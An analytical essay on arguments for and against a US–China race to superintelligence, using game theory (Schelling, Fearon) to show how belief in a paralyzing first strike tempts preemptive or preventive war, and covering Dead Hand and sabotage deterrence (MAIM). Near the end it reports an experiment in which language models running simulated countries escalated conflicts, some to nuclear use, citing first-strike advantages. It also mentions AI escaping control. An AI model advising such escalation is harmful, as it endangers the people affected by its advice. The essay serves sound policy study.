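The best argument for racing to superintelligence does not depend on anyone's profits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set it out carefully before attacking it. They write about AGI, but mean any AI powerful enough to bring a decisive strategic advantage. The argument has four premises:

1. Such AI is feasible soon.
2. A country that controls it while its rivals have none could dominate them.
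3. It matters greatly who that country is, since an authoritarian government might use its power to end freedom elsewhere for good.
4. A rival is racing already or probably will.

Supporters add that powerful AI could cure diseases and raise living standards, so delay would postpone those benefits. They also argue that researchers can learn to control advanced AI only by working with it, so a slowdown would delay safety research too. Like proponents of the dominance doctrine, they expect AI that does AI research to widen a small lead.

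Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the danger of AI is a reason to hurry. He wrote that a country far enough ahead could "cash in" part of its lead and spend the extra months making its AI safe, while a country only a week ahead could not. This is a serious point, because a close race leaves neither side time for caution. But the government would have to choose to use its lead this way. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, as it has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They also doubt that China would wait while the United States built up such a lead.

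### Two games with different advice

Much of the disagreement comes down to what each country would prefer if it could trust the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that the real situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. The difference can be as small as two numbers changing places:

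| What happens | Value to one side in a prisoner's dilemma | Value to one side in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is always better, even for a side that trusts its rival. In the trust dilemma, suppose one side thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is more than two thirds. With these numbers, a country that is 60% sure its rival will hold back races anyway. The rival may reason the same way, so two governments that both want to avoid the race can still end up in it.

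Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence should make a country prefer holding back even to racing alone and winning. If superintelligence can defeat any army, a rival has reason to risk war to stop the project. For the same reason, an AI that escaped control would be a deadly threat to the country that built it. Even an AI that obeyed would give the few people in charge of it enough power to end democracy at home. They say a country could avoid provoking its rival only if the rival did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself, which would make racing a gamble if the rival were right.

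In the formula for racing, this means that *r* and *D* rise along with *p*. Anyone who believes a weapon could paralyze a nuclear power should also expect losing control of it to be more dangerous than an ordinary industrial accident. A supporter of racing can reply that the danger exists whoever builds the AI. If China would build it anyway, the United States would remove only part of the risk by holding back, and would give up the lead.

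Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the core of that reply. They allow that racing might make sense against an opponent certain to race, but they think that certainty is unjustified and that each country influences what the other does. They also count several dangers, including AI that seizes power, AI that people use to seize power, preventive war and a gradual loss of human control. Small dangers add up. If racing adds a 2% chance of each of five independent disasters, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. Nobody knows the real figures, and the dangers are probably not fully independent, but someone who rejects one of them still has to address the others.

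The weakest part of the case for mutual restraint is verifying that the other side complies. Katzke and Futerman expected that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI because it would be separate from the rest of the economy. That looks doubtful now that one commercial model, Claude, can both write software for a bank and help American officers sort through targets in Iran. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run. They put more hope in joint safety research, which could succeed where a ban fails.

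### Promising not to use a lead

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explore how the United States could keep developing AI while persuading its rivals that it would not use a lead to destroy them. They think a decisive advantage may be impossible, but that rivals' belief in one can still be dangerous. A rival that fears for its survival might attack, or develop its own AI more recklessly to keep up.

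What American companies say and build can also feed an arms race. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. Katzke and Futerman argue that talk of lasting military superiority, such as Dario Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991," gives China and Russia reason to fear for their security. Chinese officers also have their own memories of 1991.

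A rival has to believe three things before it feels mortally threatened: that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to end the rival's independence. If Beijing put the odds of these at 40%, 50% and 50%, it would see a 10% chance of losing its independence. Convincing it that the third chance was only 25% would halve the total, even if the American lead stayed the same. Patell and Guest want to keep the fear below the level at which a government takes desperate measures, but do not expect to remove it entirely.

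Promises are easy to make, so Patell and Guest look for ones that would be damaging to break. A president could stake the country's reputation on a public commitment, or officials could require AI developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules their models follow. But a country with overwhelming power might no longer care about its reputation, and a later president might not share the intentions of the one who made the promise. Patell and Guest admit that no such measure would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States had the lead and intended to use it. Restraint is easier to demonstrate while rivals still doubt that the weapon can exist.

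## Why the belief makes striking first tempting

A government that doubts its rival's restraint can try to outbuild the rival, but that takes years, and in a crisis the government may have only hours. If it believes that whoever is hit first will be paralyzed, it has a strong reason to hit first.

Scholars of war distinguish two motives for attacking early. In a preemptive attack, a government thinks the enemy is about to strike and tries to attack first. In a preventive attack, it expects no strike soon but sees the enemy growing stronger and prefers to fight while it still has a chance. Israel's attack on Egypt's airfields in 1967 is the usual example of preemption, and its bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is an example of prevention.

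### The burglar downstairs

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, explained preemption with a story in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. A man goes downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may fire first because he thinks the man is about to shoot, or because he thinks the man expects him to shoot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and asked whether such fears could reinforce each other until two people who both preferred peace shot each other.

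He tested the idea with a simple game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim. Since *h* is less than 1, neither side wants war for its own sake. But there is a chance *P* that the other side will attack anyway, by accident or out of irrationality. For a side that makes no such mistakes itself:

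value of waiting = (1 − *P*) − *P* × *h*

value of attacking = (1 − *P*) × *h*

Waiting is better than striking first as long as *P*, the chance of a senseless attack by the other side, is less than 1 − *h*, where *h* is the value of striking first on a scale from 0 (being struck first) to 1 (peace). Schelling set *h* at 0.5, so peace holds until one side puts the chance of a senseless attack above 50%. Belief in paralysis raises *h*, because a surprise attack seems to win almost everything. If *h* is 0.9, any chance above 10% is enough to start a war.

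Schelling found that fear does not build up between two sides that act on calculation. If each has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake and *h* is 0.5, each knows that the other has no good reason to attack, so neither fears more than the original 20% risk. At 80%, both attack at once. Fear does build up when people shoot out of nervousness, because each man sees the other's fear and becomes more afraid himself. Schelling thought a government that decides by vote could behave in the same way, because more members would vote to attack as the danger rose.

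He thought unreliable warning systems were a large part of the real problem. Suppose that a real attack comes on one crisis day in 500, and that the warning system catches 99% of attacks but also gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet days. When the alarm sounds, there is about a 17% chance that it is real. A government that sets *h* at 0.5 should wait, while one that believes it can paralyze its rival and sets *h* at 0.9 should attack on the same evidence.

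### When no bargain is left

Calm governments can also be tempted to strike first. James Fearon, who doubts that AI could make a disarming strike reliable, explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He imagined two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot punish the other for breaking his promise.

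Suppose that countries A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, and that a peaceful deal would give A a share *x* and B the rest. Four numbers decide whether the deal can last:

- *p*<sub>f</sub> is A's chance of winning if A strikes first.
- *p*<sub>s</sub> is A's chance of winning if B strikes first.
- *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are what a war would cost each side, as a share of what they dispute.

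Attacking is worth *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A, so A keeps the peace only if *x* is larger than that. Attacking is worth (1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>) − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, which keeps the peace only if its own share, 1 − *x*, is larger. Rearranged, B's condition is that *x* must be smaller than *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. A share that satisfies both countries exists only if *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub> is less than *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, or:

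*p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> < *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>

The left side is the first-strike advantage, and the right side is the combined cost of the war. The table uses assumed costs of 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B.

| What the governments believe | A's chance if A strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | A wants more than | B allows less than | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
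| Surprise helps a little | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 | Any share between 0.45 and 0.60 |
| Both believe in paralysis | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.25 | None |
| Only A believes in paralysis | 0.90 (A's view) | 0.45 (B's view) | 0.80 | 0.60 | None |

The belief can make striking first tempting even if it is false, because governments decide on the odds they expect and discover the real ones only after they have attacked. With these numbers, only one state needs to hold the belief, because A would then demand a share that B sees no reason to give.

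The condition also shows why nuclear weapons have helped to keep the peace. If A's losses from retaliation would be ten times the value of what is in dispute, even a 90% chance of disarming B leaves an expected loss equal to that full value, which is the most A could win. Only belief in a nearly perfect strike would remove that restraint. The restraint is weaker once A is convinced that B is preparing to launch. A then expects terrible losses whatever it does, and may strike in the hope of destroying part of B's arsenal before B can use it.

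### Theorists who advised going first

Some advocates of paralysis drew this conclusion themselves. According to the minutes of a 1923 meeting, which Fadok quotes, Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, wanted to hit the French nation and make its people "squeal before we did." France was an ally, but it had the strongest air force within reach of Britain.

Fadok suggested in 1995 that it might be time to set aside the American distaste for "Pearl Harbor-like" preemptive strikes, which he traced to Japan's attack in December 1941. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, cited that attack when he argued against bombing the missile sites. Fadok reasoned that if control of the air, space and electronic signals decides future wars in their opening moments, a country that wants to win may have to give up "the moral high ground."

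Fadok's advice came with a condition that the record so far does not support. Japan surprised the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and lost the war. The opening nights over Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2026 went as well as any planner could hope, but both governments kept fighting. Fadok did not speak for the US government, but an enemy planner could apply the same reasoning and conclude that the Americans may strike first and that he should strike before they do.

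Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that wars often begin when an aggressor has a theory of quick victory, frequently based on new technology. Germany had one in 1914, and Hitler expected to win so quickly in 1941 that he sent his army into the Soviet Union without winter coats. The commentary also cites the quick victories that the United States expected in Iraq in 2003 and Russia expected in Ukraine in 2022. These are selected examples, and the commentary does not count leaders who believed in a quick victory but stayed at peace. It warns that AI could create the impression of a quick path to decapitation.

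### Strong and fragile forces

In *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (CNAS, 2016), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider argues that dependence on computer networks tempts both sides to move first, which she calls the capability-vulnerability paradox. One of her examples is the SA-3, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. With its original analog radar, it has an advertised 50% chance of destroying its target, and a digital upgrade raises that to between 72% and 99%. A hacker has almost nothing to attack in the old radar, but the new one relies on software and data links, and its crew may not know how to work without them.

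In Fearon's terms, the upgrade raises a state's chance of winning if it strikes first (*p*<sub>f</sub>) and may lower its chance if it strikes second (*p*<sub>s</sub>). With the old radar, the state fights about equally well whoever starts the war, but with the new one it fights far better if its network survives the first hours and perhaps worse if the network does not.

According to Schneider, both sides are tempted to strike first. The weaker country knows that it will lose unless it cripples the stronger one's networks at the start. The stronger country knows this too, so it wants to destroy the weaker one's means of attack before the weaker one can use them. She compares the problem to Japan's dependence on oil in 1941, when an American embargo threatened to immobilize its navy and weighed heavily in the decision to attack Pearl Harbor.

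Schneider's argument is more convincing for the weaker country. A preemptive strike by the stronger one can destroy jammers and missile launchers, but it cannot remove malicious software already inside the stronger country's own networks. That country can protect itself better by practicing how to fight without those networks. Schneider considered forces that use networks but do not depend on them the most stable arrangement, though they would give up some fighting power. American forces have since become more dependent on networks, as their reliance on the Maven Smart System shows. In *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions*, Schneider names centralization and dependence on data as the trends that could create incentives for instability.

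*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyberattacks can let countries release pressure without a war in calmer times, but tempt governments to act early in an acute crisis. War may seem likely anyway at that point, and cyberattacks work best as a surprise.

Hidden access to an enemy's systems also does not last. In the earlier example, hackers holding 1,000 systems had a 37% chance of staying hidden for a month. If a crisis puts the defenders on alert and makes them five times as likely to find each intrusion, that chance falls below 1%. The hackers would then have to tell their government that it must use the weapon now or probably lose it.

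### Fighting before the rival rises

Fearon thinks prevention has been a more important cause of war than preemption. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest." In Fearon's account, the declining country attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an invasion later. The rival can promise to be generous, but nobody can hold it to the promise.

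Suppose a rival has a 40% chance of winning a war this year and, because of superintelligence, will have a 90% chance from next year on. The threatened government values each year at 90% of the year before, so this year and all later years together are worth ten times as much as this year alone.

- If it fights now, it has a 60% chance of keeping everything. That is worth 6, minus the cost of the war.
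- If it waits, the rival can at best concede everything this year. Next year the rival can take it all, because the government can no longer afford to fight. Waiting is therefore worth 1.

By this calculation, attacking is the better choice unless losses from the war exceed 5, or half of everything at stake. The government can reach this conclusion just by believing that its rival will soon have a paralyzing weapon, even if it has none itself.

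Powell (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining fail, and that this is the root of both preemption and prevention. A gunslinger who holds his fire risks such a shift, because his odds drop as soon as the other man draws.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of "pre-emptive war" before one country develops it. By the usual definitions, this would be preventive war. The difference matters for policy because better information can calm a government that wrongly fears an imminent strike, but accurate news of a rival's progress may alarm a government that fears being overtaken.

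In Fearon's model, a rising country can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its new strength or giving some of it away, much as great powers once compensated each other with territory. AI is in one way easier to share than land, because the giver keeps a copy. But a transfer of AI is harder to verify, because the recipient cannot easily check whether its rival has kept a better AI model for itself.

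### Dispersal and the Dead Hand

A threatened country can also make itself harder to paralyze. If it can still fight well after being struck, *p*<sub>f</sub> falls and more deals become possible. Iran did this by letting regional commanders fight on without orders from Tehran.

Delegating the authority to launch nuclear weapons is itself risky. If 50 commanders have that authority, and each has a 0.1% chance of launching by mistake or without permission in a crisis, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. Moving weapons out of their bases is also ambiguous, because it looks the same whether a government fears an attack or plans one. Fearon argues that in 1914 leaders believed so strongly in the advantage of striking first that a few steps meant to show resolve, such as mobilizing troops, committed Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia to war.

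The Soviet Union went further in the 1980s with Dead Hand, a system designed to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, it was not fully automatic. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and sensors would then monitor for nuclear explosions. If the sensors detected explosions and contact with the high command was lost, a small crew in a bunker could order the surviving missiles to launch.

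Such a system can make a crisis safer, because leaders who trust it need not launch at the first alarm. But it also makes errors more dangerous. The Soviets kept theirs secret, so it could not deter American planners who did not know about it. Rendall and colleagues see the Soviet system as a precedent for giving launch decisions to AI, and expect the idea to appeal most to weaker countries that are losing ground. They warn that an enemy might trick the AI, and that officials under pressure might rely on it too much. Several countries have given assurances that they will keep humans involved in such decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would honor them.

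Schelling suggested a less dangerous approach. He imagined two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business. A country can likewise gain by improving its rival's warning system, or by visibly limiting its own ability to attack by surprise.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

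In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues call their scheme of deterrence by sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They describe a ladder of increasingly serious steps:

1. Spies learn what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training of the AI.
3. Hackers openly attack a datacenter's cooling or power supply.
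4. Missiles or bombs destroy the datacenter.
5. The attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat already exists and that governments can make it more stable. They want rivals to agree on what each step of escalation means, build datacenters far from cities, and open them to inspection so that nobody attacks one that only runs consumer services. They compare the temptation to act with that of the early nuclear age, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program. The United States did neither, so this history is also evidence that governments hold back.

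The comparison with mutual assured destruction fails because of timing. Nuclear retaliation still works after the other side has attacked, but sabotage has to succeed before the rival's project does. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. At that rate, rivals who would have had a year's warning would have about five weeks.

Secret sabotage also fits badly with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues like that training runs are unpredictable, because this gives attackers cover. But a government that cannot tell sabotage from an ordinary software fault may blame its rival for a fault, or fail to notice an attack that was meant as a warning.

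Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would work, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They concede that either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and could become a target in an AI race. They cite an assessment by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Patell and Guest, estimates of the chance of preventive war over AI vary widely, with Hendrycks and colleagues giving high estimates and researchers at the think tank RAND giving low ones.

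### Why leaders usually hold back

The main objection to this argument is that preemptive wars hardly ever happen. The political scientist Dan Reiter counted them in 1995 and found only three since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War, and Israel's attack in 1967. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* gives the usual explanation, that the advantage of striking first rarely exceeds the losses from fighting a war.

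Leaders also risk losing political support if they fire the first shot. On October 6, 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, knew that an attack was coming within hours but refused to let the air force strike first because she feared losing American support. Even in July 1914, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, tried hard to avoid looking like the aggressor because he needed the Social Democrats' support at home and hoped that Britain would stay out.

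Fearon thinks it is implausible that the advantage of attacking first could rule out every peaceful deal. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about that advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He concludes that such beliefs mostly make other quarrels more dangerous, because they leave fewer possible deals. He adds that new weapons may even discourage war if they make both total victory and total defeat more likely, since governments that care most about survival will not want to gamble. British leaders in the 1930s feared a knockout blow and made concessions to Germany instead of attacking it.

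Reiter's count is good evidence against expecting a preemptive war in any given crisis. It is weaker evidence about how a government would act if it believed in paralysis as strongly as the table describes, because few governments have ever held such a belief about their own weapons. The count also leaves out preventive wars. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 were closer to preventive, because the attackers cited a nuclear program that had not yet produced a bomb.

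### What AI adds

Governments can count missiles but, as Rendall and colleagues point out, cannot easily count or measure AI. Two rivals could therefore both expect to win. According to Fearon, the two sides also judged their chances differently before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed its claims of strength, and Japan could not have explained its plan without ruining it.

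The same difficulty is greater with a cyberweapon, because its owner cannot prove that it works without showing the victim what to repair. The weapon is therefore hard to use as a threat and more useful in an actual attack. Secrecy also makes false beliefs about whether the weapon would work harder to correct.

AI could also reduce the danger. Rendall and colleagues note that it could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone than people to misjudge a rival. In the warning example, cutting false alarms from 1% of quiet days to 0.1% would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 17% to 66%. Governments would face fewer false alarms but have more reason to act on each alarm, including any false ones.

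Few studies have tested this directly. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes a wargame with 580 players. Some teams had secret access to the enemy's nuclear command system, and some knew that their own system was vulnerable. Fear of this vulnerability did not lead players to use nuclear weapons preemptively, but it did encourage some to delegate or automate launch decisions. Players who were overconfident in their secret access posed a greater danger because they attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. This supports the concern about belief in paralysis, but the players did not face real deaths, and the game tested cyberattacks without AI.

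In a 2024 experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let five language models run simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts at times, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons, and some justified their choices by citing the advantages of striking first. Developers have since replaced those models with far more capable ones, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would advise a government. Researchers could repeat the experiment and vary only what they tell the models about the advantage of surprise, to measure how much the belief changes the advice.
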